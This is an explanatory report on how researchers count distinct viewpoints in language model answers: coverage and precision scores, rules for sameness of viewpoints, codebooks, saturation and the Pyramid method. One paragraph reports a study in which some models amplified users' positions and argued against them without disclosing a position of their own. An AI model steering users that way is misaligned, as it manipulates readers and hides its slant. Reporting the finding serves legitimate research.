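# Counting distinct viewpoints in language model outputs, and how well people and machines agree on the count

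## What does a pluralism score count?

A pluralism score measures how much of the range of human viewpoints on a question appears in the answers of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers compute these scores for questions with no agreed correct answer, such as whether a country should tighten its gun laws or whether a city should keep cars out of its centre. They usually list the viewpoints people hold, check which of them the model's answer contains, and report the share. The share depends on the list, which researchers can write in more than one defensible way. For example, "traffic fouls the air" and "traffic kills pedestrians" can count as two viewpoints or as a single concern for health.

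### Why people want to know

Chatbots are a minor but growing source of news and explanation. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, as did 17% of the youngest age group. Only 1% called AI their main source. The most common use was to ask a follow-up question, so many of these users want an explanation as well as a headline. An explanation of a contested matter can leave viewpoints out.

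There is evidence that models leave out some viewpoints. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 195 New York Times debates, each with several invited contributors, and had five leading models write essays on the same questions. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique, meaning nobody else in the debate argued substantially the same thing. The figure was 3.4% among the models, taking one representative argument from each.

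Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, connect this kind of narrowing with an older worry that mass media influence what the public thinks about by choosing which topics to cover. If a few models become a main route to knowledge, they argue, that influence passes to the institutions behind the models, which are often private. They do not consider all narrowing a loss, since training that makes a model more accurate or less toxic also shrinks the range of what it is likely to write.

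Readers cannot easily correct for a slanted answer, because the slant may not show. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 220 contested questions. On public policy, three of six models adopted and amplified the user's position, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. Of the responses that argued against the user's stated position, 85% never mentioned that the model had a position of its own. The study measured steering rather than the number of viewpoints in an answer, but its findings explain the appeal of a measurement from outside.

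Developers have also begun to train models to express a wider range of viewpoints. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to give pluralistic answers. When developers train a model to raise its pluralism score, a flaw in how the score counts viewpoints can change what the model writes.

### Three kinds of pluralism

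Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which sets out three ways a model can be pluralistic.

Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if its response to a question contains every reasonable answer. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question x is its Overton window, W(x). (In political science, the term means the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) They write the condition for a model M as M(x) = W(x), which, read literally, also requires that the response include no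 unreasonable answer.

A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully reflect, in its answers, a viewpoint, value or community that someone specifies. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose people hold three positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, and keep current access. An Overton test checks whether the response sets out all three. In a steerable test, the researcher tells the model to prioritize people with limited mobility and checks whether it does. A distributional test needs population figures. If 50% want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers, sampled many times, should split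 in about those proportions.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A model whose answers match a 50/30/20 split perfectly may still present only one position in each answer. A measure of distributional fit can also hide an omission. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a question on which 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three different answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance between the two distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences) is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model has dropped the answer that 10% of the group chose.

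In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) applied both kinds of measure to the same texts. They grouped sentences from book reviews into clusters with similar content, then compared reviews by models with reviews by people. Some models covered nearly all the clusters but gave too small a share of their text to the rarer clusters. The paper measures coverage across a whole collection of reviews. A collection can be broad even when each review in it is narrow, so the coverage figure is not comparable with a score for a single answer.

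Scores that count viewpoints are mostly meant to measure Overton pluralism, the least studied kind. Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 papers by kind of pluralism and human reference population. Some papers fit several classes, so there were 38 entries, four of them for Overton pluralism.

Overton pluralism also differs from political neutrality, since a bland centrist answer can offend nobody and still omit most of the views in the Overton window. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares seven models' scores on OvertonBench, its test of Overton pluralism, with other researchers' data on how politically slanted people perceived the models to be. The models perceived as more neutral tended to be less pluralistic, with a correlation of −0.41, though seven models are too few to put much weight on that number.

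A longer list of viewpoints is not always better. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window can lead to false balance, in which a weakly supported position appears equal to a strong one. One remedy they suggest is to state how much support each answer has.

### Coverage, weighted coverage and precision

The reference set is the list of viewpoints against which researchers score an answer. The basic score is coverage:

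coverage = viewpoints in the reference set that the answer contains ÷ all viewpoints in the reference set

It runs from 0 to 1, and a model's overall score is normally its average over many questions. Every viewpoint counts equally, whether half the population holds it or one person in fifty. Weighted coverage replaces the count with population shares:

weighted coverage = sum of the shares of people who hold the viewpoints that the answer contains

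Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on a question about gun control. In their example, an answer contains two of them: that stricter laws would reduce violence (about 61% of participants) and a mixed position in favour of both regulation and gun rights (about 5%). The answer's coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage is about 0.66.

Weighting viewpoints by prevalence can reverse the ranking of two answers. On the same figures, an answer with only the 61% viewpoint has a coverage of 0.17 and a weighted coverage of 0.61, while an answer with the other five viewpoints has 0.83 and 0.39. Which answer is better depends on the purpose. Poole-Dayan and colleagues regard the unweighted score as faithful to the theory and the weighted one as more practical when there are many rare viewpoints. However, an anonymous peer reviewer of Mundada, Surana and colleagues' *Evaluating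 Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) objected that its test, PluralEval, mostly treats a view from a few Reddit comments like a much more popular one. The reviewer held that the idea of an Overton window does not disregard prevalence.

Weighted coverage also works best when each person belongs to exactly one viewpoint, because the shares then add up to 100%. If viewpoints are reasons, one person can hold several, and the shares need rescaling before their sum is meaningful.

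Both kinds of coverage reward an answer for what it includes and ignore whatever else it contains. A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore argue that researchers should report coverage together with what they call validity, which is better known as precision:

precision = viewpoints in the answer that belong to the reference set ÷ all viewpoints in the answer

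Kim and colleagues' data show why both numbers matter. When they asked each model for a deliberately varied set of essays, a typical model recovered 50% to 55% of the distinct human main arguments. Only 47.6% to 60.3% of the models' own arguments overlapped substantially with anything a human contributor wrote. For instance, in a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, one model argued that sterilisation hinders authentic human connection, a point none of the nine human writers made.

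Low precision of this kind partly reflects the small number of human essays used as a reference, so it doesn't prove that the models invented viewpoints. The corpus has 1,039 essays for 195 debates, or about five per debate, and many people may accept an argument that appears in none of those five essays.

Paraphrases can also distort both precision and coverage. Suppose an answer contains one viewpoint from the reference set and one that nobody holds, so its precision is 1/2. If the answer adds two paraphrases of the supported viewpoint and the researcher counts each separately, precision rises to 3/4 although the answer contains no new viewpoint. Duplicates in the reference set distort coverage. If the set lists both "cleaner air" and "less air pollution", an answer gets credit twice for one sentence. Wu and Bodhwani therefore call for deduplication as well as a validity check. But removing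 duplicates requires a rule for when two statements are the same, and no formula for coverage provides one.

### The five decisions behind a score

The choices are easier to see in an invented example, where the question is "Should city centres be closed to private cars?" Ten claims (single assertions) fall under five reasons, and the reasons fall under two stances, for and against.

| Stance | Reason | Claims |
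|---|---|---|
| For | Health | The air would be cleaner; there would be fewer crashes; people would walk more |
| For | Street life | Streets would be less noisy; there would be room for cafés |
| Against | Access | Disabled people would struggle to get in; so would families with small children |
| Against | Trade | Shops would lose customers |
| Against | Fairness | The ban would hurt people who live far from public transport; it would hurt low-paid shift workers |

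Anyone who wants to score an answer to this question has to make five decisions, whether or not they write them down.

1. Choose the unit, the stretch of text that gets a label. Majer and colleagues use the sentence, while Mundada and colleagues cut text into smaller "atomic" claims. The sentence "A ban would clean the air but strand shift workers" contains a claim on each side, and a rule of one label per sentence loses one of them.

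2. Decide when two units express the same viewpoint. Cleaner air and fewer crashes are different claims that support the same reason. Kim and colleagues had a judge model, a language model that does the labelling in place of a person, grade the overlap between each pair of arguments as equivalent, strong, weak or different. They treated the top two grades as a match. A stricter cut-off would have made more arguments unique, for humans and models alike. Majer and colleagues state outright that the appropriate level of granularity, or fineness of division, depends on context.

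3. Build the reference set. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and then polling again to remove those with too little support. Everything turns on who takes part. If a survey reaches only people who live in the centre, the claim about distance from public transport may never enter the list. An answer that leaves it out then loses nothing, and an answer that includes it loses precision.

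4. Match the answer to the reference set. "Some traders fear for their sales, but the fear is exaggerated" mentions the trade reason and dismisses it in the same breath. A coder who looks for mentions will record a match, and a shopkeeper who wants to see the case made properly may not. OvertonBench leaves this judgement to people who hold the viewpoint; other tests use a judge model.

5. Aggregate the matches into a number. This is the choice between coverage and weighted coverage, with or without precision beside them. Equal weights make the result sensitive to the earlier decisions. Wu and Bodhwani observe, about systems that combine the outputs of several models, that splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence "without any change in human opinion". The same holds for a score: if health becomes three viewpoints in the reference set while trade remains one, health has three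 times the weight.

Suppose one answer to the question about city centres, A, makes all five claims in favour of closing them to cars and none against. Another answer, B, makes one health claim in favour, that the air would be cleaner, and one claim from each of the three reasons against: disabled people would struggle to get in, shops would lose customers, and shift workers would suffer. A would score higher if we counted claims, but B would score higher if we counted the sides represented. A resident who wants the cars gone because of the noise would find her reason only in A, and a shopkeeper worried about losing customers would find his only in B.

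## When do two statements express the same viewpoint?

Whether answer A or answer B is broader depends on when two claims count as one viewpoint. Researchers can choose among at least six rules for deciding this, and the rules give different results even for some ordinary pairs of statements.

### Six rules of sameness

Under each rule, two statements express the same viewpoint if they meet the condition given.

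- Stance rule: they take the same side (for, against or neither) on a stated target. The target here is the proposal to close city centres to private cars.
- Reason rule: they take the same side and offer the same reason for it.
- Entailment rule: each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false.
- Value rule: they rest on the same underlying value, such as health or fairness.
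- Closeness rule: their meanings are closer than a chosen threshold. A program usually turns each statement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists.
- Endorsement rule: the same people accept both, and the same people reject both. Some benchmarks use a relative of this rule when they group people by their votes.

The reason rule only splits groups that the stance rule would form, whereas the value rule can group statements that the other two rules would separate. "A ban is fair to people who cannot afford a car" and "A ban is unfair to shift workers who need one" both appeal to fairness but take opposite sides, so a researcher who counted values alone would record a single viewpoint.

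### Six hard pairs

A person can apply four of these rules just by reading the statements. The table shows the verdicts for six pairs, where "ban" means a ban on private cars in the centre.

| Pair | Stance rule | Reason rule | Entailment rule | Value rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ban cars, for cleaner air" / "Ban cars, for quieter streets" | Same | Different | Different | Unclear |
| "A ban would mean fewer visitors, so adopt it" / "A ban would mean fewer visitors, so reject it" | Different | Different | Different | Different |
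| "A ban would shut some people out" / "A ban would shut some disabled people out" | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| "A ban will cost shops customers" / "A ban may cost shops customers" | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| "Ban all private cars" / "Ban private cars, but exempt disabled drivers" | Unclear | Different | Different | Different |
| "Driving into the centre is morally right" / "Driving into the centre is socially acceptable" | Same | Unclear | Different | Unclear |

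Some of these verdicts depend on which parts of a statement a researcher compares. A resident who wants quiet and a shopkeeper who wants trade could both predict fewer visitors and draw opposite conclusions from that. If the researcher splits their statements into claims and keeps only the prediction, the two speakers count as one viewpoint under any rule.

The reason rule counts the two statements about people shut out of the centre as one viewpoint only because "access" is a broad label. If "access for disabled people" were a separate label, the rule would count them as two. So applying the rule requires a list of reasons, and someone has to decide how specific the reasons on it should be.

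Statements with exemptions are hard to classify under the stance rule. A coder choosing only between "for" and "against" will probably label "ban private cars, but exempt disabled drivers" as "for", though they may use a third label if there is one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, for instance, included a mixed position as a separate viewpoint for their gun-control question.

The pair about morality and acceptability adapts an example from a peer reviewer of PluralEval, the test by Mundada and colleagues. The reviewer worried that one group of opinions might merely restate another, and gave "morally right" and "socially acceptable according to norms" as a possible case. The two can differ, since a resident may think that driving into town is wrong but know that nobody minds. But in a thread where strangers judge someone's conduct, people may use either phrase to mean "you did nothing wrong".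 Mundada and colleagues replied that human annotators preferred their groups to those of a rival method 65.5% of the time. That is some evidence that their groups are more distinct than the rival's, but it doesn't settle whether this pair is one viewpoint or two.

The closeness rule needs a program, and programs can miss a small difference that matters. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, tested this on biological hypotheses, each a chain of causes running from an initial event to an observed result. They replaced the initial event and kept the rest of the chain, which by their definition produced a different explanation. A measure of word overlap separated none of these pairs, embeddings separated 8%, and a judge model with written criteria separated 83%. The test used hypotheses rather than opinions, but "so adopt it" and "so reject it" also mark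 one decisive difference between statements that share a lot of text.

Majer and colleagues grouped book reviews by embedding, which produced a similar error. One cluster contained both "Read this book before you die" and a reader's complaint about not seeing why the book was on so many recommended lists. The sentences share a topic but express opposite opinions of the book.

Applying the endorsement rule requires a survey, and the result can depend on who is surveyed. If every supporter of a ban accepts both the clean air argument and the noise argument, and every opponent rejects both, the two arguments count as one viewpoint. In a city where some supporters accept only the noise argument, they count as two. The rule also merges unrelated statements that everyone accepts, such as "children should be safe" and "shops matter".

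### The same assertions with different emphasis

The entailment rule separates all six pairs in the table, but it merges some statements that people react to differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), a survey of differences in meaning between necessarily equivalent statements, gives the example of a job applicant who can be described as having a 40% chance of success or a 60% chance of failure. Neither description can be true without the other, but people are more inclined to believe in a good outcome when they hear the first. Psychologists call this a framing effect. A city could use it by announcing that 70% of shops would keep all their customers instead of saying that 30% would lose some.

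Emphasis can even change the side a speaker seems to take. "A ban would cost some shops trade, but it would clean the air" and "A ban would clean the air, but it would cost some shops trade" make the same two claims. Most readers would guess that the person who ends on clean air supports the ban and the person who ends on lost trade opposes it. A researcher who splits the sentences into claims finds no difference between them, but one who labels the stance of each whole sentence may find opposite viewpoints.

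Some philosophers define a sentence's content by its topic and the circumstances in which it is true. Under this definition, "2 + 2 = 4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular" differ in content because they are about different things, even though both are true in all circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Igor Douven's objection that this theory does not explain when two simple sentences have the same topic. Deciding whether statements share a topic is most of the difficulty in counting viewpoints.

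### Why some rules cannot sort statements into groups

Counting viewpoints normally requires a partition, which puts every statement in exactly one group. A rule for matching statements produces a partition only if it is symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C).

Entailment can hold in only one direction. "A ban would shut some disabled people out" entails "A ban would shut some people out", but not the reverse. This is not a problem when a researcher matches an answer to a reference set, because an answer that names disabled people contains the general point. Mundada and colleagues use entailment in this way, with a judge model to check whether an answer entails a listed viewpoint. But to build the list, a researcher has to decide whether the general and the specific statement are one entry or two, and the result of a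 one-way entailment test depends on which statement is taken as the premise.

Judge models can add their own asymmetry. When Byun and colleagues asked their judge model whether two hypotheses were the same, reversing the order of the hypotheses changed 5.6% of its decisions, although order should not matter to that question.

Closeness of meaning is symmetric but not transitive. Take four statements about the centre:

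- A: "Cars should be kept out."
- B: "Cars should be kept out unless the driver needs to come in."
- C: "Drivers should be able to come in if they need to."
- D: "Drivers should be able to come in whenever they like."

Each statement is close to the next, but A is a ban and D is the absence of one. Suppose, for illustration, that a program represents the statements as arrows, with 25 degrees between each statement and the next. Programs commonly measure closeness by the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way. The cosine is 0.91 for neighbours, 0.64 for statements two steps apart and 0.26 for A and D. With a threshold of 0.9, A matches B, B matches C and C matches D. If matching statements always go in the same group, all four count as one viewpoint.

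A stricter rule might require every pair within a group to match. That would keep A and D apart, but it would allow more than one grouping. Putting A with B and C with D gives two viewpoints, while putting B with C and leaving A and D on their own gives three.

The count can also depend on chance. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured how many distinct answers a model gives when asked the same thing repeatedly. They count two answers as different if a reader who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The program they trained to apply this rule agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs. To form groups, it compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group whose chosen member matches it, or starts a new group if none does.

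Suppose this procedure processes the four statements in the order B, C, A, D, and the only matching pairs are A and B, B and C, and C and D. B and C form a group. A joins them if the program randomly picks B for the comparison, and starts its own group if it picks C. D joins the group that contains C only if the program picks C. The same four statements in the same order can therefore yield one viewpoint with probability 1/6, two with probability 7/12 and three with probability 1/4.

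A researcher can avoid this by asking a judge model to sort all the answers at once. In *MemBubble* (2026), a test of how a model's memory of a user affects the diversity of its answers, the judge's instructions require every answer to appear in exactly one group, so the result is always a partition. The judge must therefore split each chain somewhere, but this requirement doesn't determine whether to separate A from B or B from C.

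Other rules have the same problem in milder forms. The reason rule sorts statements into non-overlapping groups if each statement gives exactly one reason. "A ban would clean the air and quieten the streets" gives two, so it matches both a statement about clean air and a statement about quiet streets, even though those two share no reason. The researcher has to split it first. The endorsement rule is transitive if it requires identical lists of supporters, but real surveys hardly ever produce those. If a researcher accepts 95% overlap among 100 people, five people could respond differently at each step along a chain of four statements, so the first and last could differ by 15 people.

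The stance rule and the entailment rule both sort statements into groups that don't overlap, at least when each statement has one clear stance. But the stance rule produces very few groups, and the entailment rule produces a great many. Most researchers who count viewpoints want a number in between.

### Is there a correct division?

If there were a correct way to divide opinions into viewpoints, a researcher could try to discover it and treat departures from it as errors. Philosophers of argument have similarly looked for a principled way to count arguments.

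Wreen (1998), in *A Few Remarks On The Individuation Of Arguments*, compared three ways to count arguments. The logician Irving Copi counted conclusions, so any number of reasons for one conclusion made one argument. This is close to the stance rule. Monroe Beardsley, who also wrote a logic textbook, counted connected structures of reasoning, however many conclusions they contained. Wreen preferred to count inferences, the steps from premises to a conclusion. He pointed out that Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence are surely five arguments, even though they share a conclusion. If one proof were hopeless and another succeeded, no single grade would fit both.

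That point about grading is the best reason to think that some divisions are more correct than others. If measurements showed that a ban left the air as dirty as before, the claim that it reduces crashes could still be true. Anyone who had merged the two claims into "health" could not say what the measurements had refuted. Whether evidence can refute one claim without refuting the other depends on the claims themselves, not on the interests of whoever is counting.

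Katzav and Reed (2004), in *On Argumentation Schemes and the Natural Classification of Arguments*, also wanted to classify arguments by their own properties. They observed that arguments can be correctly sorted by whether John mentioned them, but that this reveals nothing about what arguments are. They agreed with Wreen that independent reasons make separate arguments, but disagreed with him about chains, where the conclusion of one step is a premise of the next. In "A ban would cut traffic, so the air would be cleaner, so fewer children would have asthma, so we should adopt it", Wreen would count three arguments and Katzav and Reed could count one. A benchmark designer therefore has no settled answer to use, though there may still be a right number.

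The opposing position is that the right division depends on the purpose of the count. Wreen, Katzav and Reed all accepted much of this. Wreen thought Copi's and Beardsley's looser counts were harmless, and often more convenient, in everyday talk and in teaching. Katzav and Reed accepted that other classifications are also correct and chose theirs because it would be useful for work in artificial intelligence.

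Two researchers who divide the same opinions differently may be unable to settle their dispute because they want to know different things. One may want to know whether an answer gives both sides, and the other whether it gives each side's reasons. Shecaira (2016), in *How to Disagree About Argument Schemes*, discusses a similar dispute between two philosophers over how to write out an argument by analogy. Bruce Waller included a general principle among the premises, and Trudy Govier objected that people who argue by analogy often state no such principle. On Shecaira's reading, Waller was showing how people should argue and Govier was describing how they do, so there was little for them to disagree about.

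Different purposes can require different distinctions, not just more or less detail, so divisions do not all lie on one scale from coarse to fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument against such a scale for meaning. Lois Lane, who does not know that Clark Kent is Superman, can know that Clark Kent is in New York without knowing that Superman is. The two names are interchangeable when explaining why he is there. But a fact can explain why a statement of that fact is true, and cannot explain itself. Explanation therefore requires distinguishing the fact from the statement's truth, even though Lois knows one whenever she knows the other. So knowledge and explanation each require a distinction that the other does not. Similarly, counting viewpoints by stance merges the cases for clean air and quiet streets, and separates the resident from the shopkeeper who both expect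 fewer visitors. Counting by reason alone separates the first pair and merges the second.

In *Hyperintensionality*, a debate with his fellow philosopher Timothy Williamson, Fine (2026) likewise held that how finely a language should distinguish sentences depends on one's purposes. "Johnny is having ice cream" is logically equivalent to "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate", but a parent who allows Johnny ice cream has not allowed him chocolate as well. Williamson warned that people can mistake a difference in wording for a difference in the world. Furze and gorse are two names for one plant, yet "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds like a good explanation and "because furze is furze" does not. Given this warning, a reference set should not count "close the centre to cars" and "close the centre to automobiles" as two viewpoints, whatever its purpose.

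Existing tests show how much the purpose matters. The answers "yes, for cleaner air" and "yes, for quieter streets" could well be different under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, since a reader of one would learn something from the other. The judge's instructions in *MemBubble* include the same rule, but also treat answers as equivalent if they give the same answer to the question, whatever the explanation, so these two would count as one. Majer and colleagues counted the same book reviews in two ways. Reviews by Gemini 2.5, writing as a range of invented people, covered 97.9% of the clusters when the researchers grouped similar sentences, but 33.8% when they grouped whole reviews by their mixture of topics. Both figures are valid, because the model mentioned nearly everything that human reviewers mention but did not combine those things in as many ways.

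For someone building a benchmark, the purpose-relative position seems stronger. Its main danger is that a developer could pick whichever purpose gives the best score. Stating the purpose and the rule before scoring removes much of that freedom, and also makes it possible to identify a judge's errors. Byun and colleagues defined explanations with different initial events as different before they varied their judge's instructions. The judge separated only 38% of these pairs when it had no written criteria, and 96% when it was told to compare the chains part by part. Because the definition came first, the judge's failure to separate the other 62% counts as error rather than as another opinion about how different the explanations were.

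## How do human coders build a list of viewpoints and handle disagreement?

A researcher who counts viewpoints by the rule "same side, same reason" still has to decide whether a complaint about prams concerns access or fairness. Social scientists have made such decisions for decades when sorting interviews and open-ended survey answers. They record their decisions in a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and examples that coders use to label texts. The finished list can serve as the reference set for a pluralism score.

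### Writing and testing a codebook

Coders start with a sample of texts, which for the car ban might be letters to the council, comments under news stories and interviews with residents. If they read only the letters, they will learn mostly about the views of people who write to councils.

Next the team drafts categories, either taking them from a theory, such as a published list of human values, or developing them while reading the texts. Categories from a theory are easier to compare with earlier work, but they may not cover an argument the theorist never considered. Categories developed from the texts fit the sample well but may not suit other people's opinions.

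Each category then needs a codebook entry. Teaching material from Columbia University lists the standard elements as a name, a definition, guidance on when to use the category and when not to use it, and an example passage. MacQueen and colleagues described much the same format in 1998, in *Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis*. The guidance on when not to use a category is important because it sets the border with neighbouring categories.

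Two or more coders now label the same texts independently, compare their labels and look for the cause of each difference. Often the cause is a gap in a codebook entry, which the team fills before trying another batch. When the team stops finding gaps in new batches, it freezes the codebook and codes the remaining texts. If it changes a rule after that, it has to recheck every text it has already coded so that the same rules apply to all the data.

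Coders' agreement on the texts they used to write their codebook doesn't reliably predict their agreement on new texts. They remember what they decided about the difficult passages, and they worded the rules to fit those passages. Suppose two coders argue about a letter on prams, decide that it concerns access, and add "includes prams" to the entry for access. They will agree about that letter from now on, but they may still disagree about a letter from a musician who needs to bring in a double bass.

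Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, avoided this problem. They studied teachers' messages to an AI assistant, using a codebook of 72 categories that came from a different sample of conversations. Three coders went through three rounds of practice, in which they discussed their results and recorded borderline cases, and then worked independently. On about 285 messages that all three had coded, the average Jaccard similarity between two coders (the number of categories both chose divided by the number either chose) was 0.52. People with relevant training and a shared protocol therefore still chose noticeably different categories from the 72.

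Researchers can also check whether the list is complete by coding texts they didn't use to build it. In *Dynamic resilience and adaptation among Chinese military veterans*, an interview study, the researchers built their codebook on 25 interviews, then coded 12 more they had set aside and needed no new categories. They settled their coding differences on those 12 by discussion, so this step tested whether the list was complete but not how well the coders agreed when working independently.

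### One entry and one changed rule

Here is a possible entry for one of the reasons against the car ban.

| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Access (against the ban) |
| Definition | The ban would make it hard or impossible for some people to get into the centre. |
| Use when | The writer mentions people, or a kind of trip, that depend on a car. |
| Do not use when | The objection is that shops would lose customers (use Trade), or that the ban would burden people who are already badly paid or badly served by public transport (use Fairness). |
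| Example | "My mother can't walk from the bus stop, so she would never see the centre again." |
| Near miss | "The night cleaners earn the least and would have no way in." (Use Fairness.) |

Suppose the coders keep disagreeing about cases like the night cleaners, and the team deletes the second half of the exclusion rule. The team then moves the claims about shift workers and people who live far from public transport to Access, because both groups would find it harder to get in. That leaves no claims under Fairness, so the team drops it, and the list shrinks from five reasons to four.

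The shorter list also changes the scores of the two answers from the start of the report. Answer A made every claim for the ban and none against it, so its coverage rises from two reasons out of five (0.40) to two out of four (0.50). Answer B made one claim about health and one for each reason against the ban, so its coverage falls from four out of five (0.80) to three out of four (0.75). The gap between them narrows from 0.40 to 0.25, even though the answers themselves are unchanged.

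The original rule is useful because merging the two objections could mislead a council. An exemption for disabled drivers would answer much of the Access objection but do nothing for the night cleaners, and the council might think it had dealt with both. However, coders can apply the new rule more consistently.

### How finely to divide, and when to stop

Researchers call a preference for a few broad categories lumping and a preference for many narrow ones splitting. Splitting is easier to undo, because a team can merge narrow categories later but can't divide a broad one without rereading the texts. But it also creates more boundaries between categories for coders to disagree about. Liu and colleagues note that studies with two or a handful of categories usually report high agreement, while even trained people struggle with complex schemes.

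A two-level codebook is a common compromise. Health might be a broad category, with clean air, crashes and exercise as narrow ones beneath it. Two coders who choose different narrow categories can still agree at the broad level. This doesn't help with the night cleaners, because the dispute is about which broad category they belong to.

Most codebooks also need a residual category, usually called "other", for relevant statements that fit nowhere else. Without one, coders either force an unusual statement into the nearest category or ignore it. However, "other" can't count as a viewpoint, because it can contain unrelated statements such as "The police could never enforce it" and "The centre would be dead at night". If many statements end up there, the list is incomplete. If researchers leave "other" out of the reference set, the score won't reflect the unusual viewpoints in it.

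Teams usually stop collecting texts when new ones no longer produce new categories, a point known as saturation. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, proposed a way to calculate it. The researcher counts the categories in the first four to six interviews, then the new categories in the next two or three. If the new ones amount to 5% or less of the original count, the researcher can stop. For example, if the first four interviews produce 20 categories and the next two add one more, the increase is 5%, which meets the threshold. A stricter version requires no new categories. In *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of Australian aged care homes that used this method, the number of new categories fell from 22 in the first interview with a family carer to none by the fifth.

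A pluralism score probably needs many more people than that. Common ideas turn up early. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation that if 55% of a population shares an idea, a random sample of six people has a better than 99% chance of including someone who holds it. But in the gun-control example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, only about 5% of participants held the mixed position. A random sample of 12 people would miss a viewpoint that rare 54% of the time, and a team would need 59 people for a 95% chance of finding it, even if everyone who held it mentioned it.

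Earlier research on saturation also involved fairly uniform groups. In one study of 60 interviews with sex workers in West Africa, 92% of the themes appeared in the first 12 interviews. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* reports the researchers' caution that a more varied sample or a broader question would probably require more interviews. Both conditions apply to a contested public question. Broad categories also saturate before narrow ones, so a team that stops after hearing about health, access and trade may not yet have heard about a narrower concern such as asthma.

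*Open-ended interview questions and saturation* points out that researchers usually want the most important ideas, not every idea. Finding those is nearly enough for weighted coverage, but not for unweighted coverage. Missing a viewpoint that 2% of people hold can change the weighted score by only about 0.02.

### The Pyramid method

Researchers who evaluated summaries of news articles faced a similar problem in the early 2000s. Two people who summarize the same articles will choose different facts, and both summaries may be good. Nenkova and Passonneau proposed a solution in 2004, and *The Pyramid Method*, which they later wrote with McKeown, explains it at greater length.

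Annotators compare several human summaries of the same material and look for passages that express the same content, even if the wording differs. Each piece of content becomes a unit, weighted by the number of summaries that contain it. The method is called the Pyramid method because usually a few units appear in nearly all the summaries and many appear in only one.

Suppose four residents each summarize the debate about the car ban. All four mention cleaner air, three mention disabled visitors, two mention lost trade and one mentions room for cafés, so the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A chatbot's summary mentions cleaner air and cafés, for a total of 5. The best possible summary with two units would mention cleaner air and disabled visitors, for a total of 7. The chatbot's score is 5/7, or 0.71.

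The Pyramid score is close to weighted coverage, which would be 5/10, or 0.50, with the same weights. The Pyramid score is higher because it compares the summary with the best possible one of the same size, so a short text isn't penalized for its length. (A later variant uses the average size of the human summaries instead.) The score is therefore a good test of whether a writer chose the right things to include, but a weaker test of how much of the debate a reader sees.

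Weighting by people also limits the effect of splitting. If two of the four residents mentioned soot and the other two mentioned exhaust fumes, annotators could record one unit with a weight of 4 or two units with a weight of 2 each. Either way, clean air contributes 4 points to the total. In unweighted coverage, the split would double its influence. This doesn't hold if the same residents mention both soot and fumes, because each of them then counts twice. Splitting can also change the order of importance. As a single unit, clean air ranks above disabled visitors, but soot and fumes each rank below them.

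The weights measure how many writers thought a point was worth mentioning, not how many agree with it. For example, a fair-minded supporter of the ban would still include the problem of disabled visitors in a summary. Researchers who want to know what share of a population holds each view need a survey.

### Codebooks by language models

Language models can now draft and apply codebooks. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, tested eight models on 668 workplace interviews in six sets. For each set, every model read the same 15 interviews and wrote a two-level codebook. The models could create up to six broad categories, each with up to five narrow ones, but were told to keep the categories well separated and as few as possible.

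The 48 codebooks differed a lot in length. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 narrow categories and DeepSeek v4-pro averaged 25. For workload, GPT-4.1 wrote three categories and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote five, including separate ones for working hours and recovery time. Longer lists did not always cover more passages. DeepSeek assigned a category to 66% of passages, while Opus, which averaged 22 categories, assigned one to 74%. Each model wrote only one codebook per set, so some of the variation may be chance. Tamme and colleagues had no human codebook for comparison, so they could not judge which list was best.

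All eight models then applied the codebooks that Opus had written. Repeated runs of the same model agreed well, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. (On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.) Agreement between different models was only about 0.69. A researcher who reported one model's agreement with itself over three runs would therefore make the codebook seem clearer than it was.

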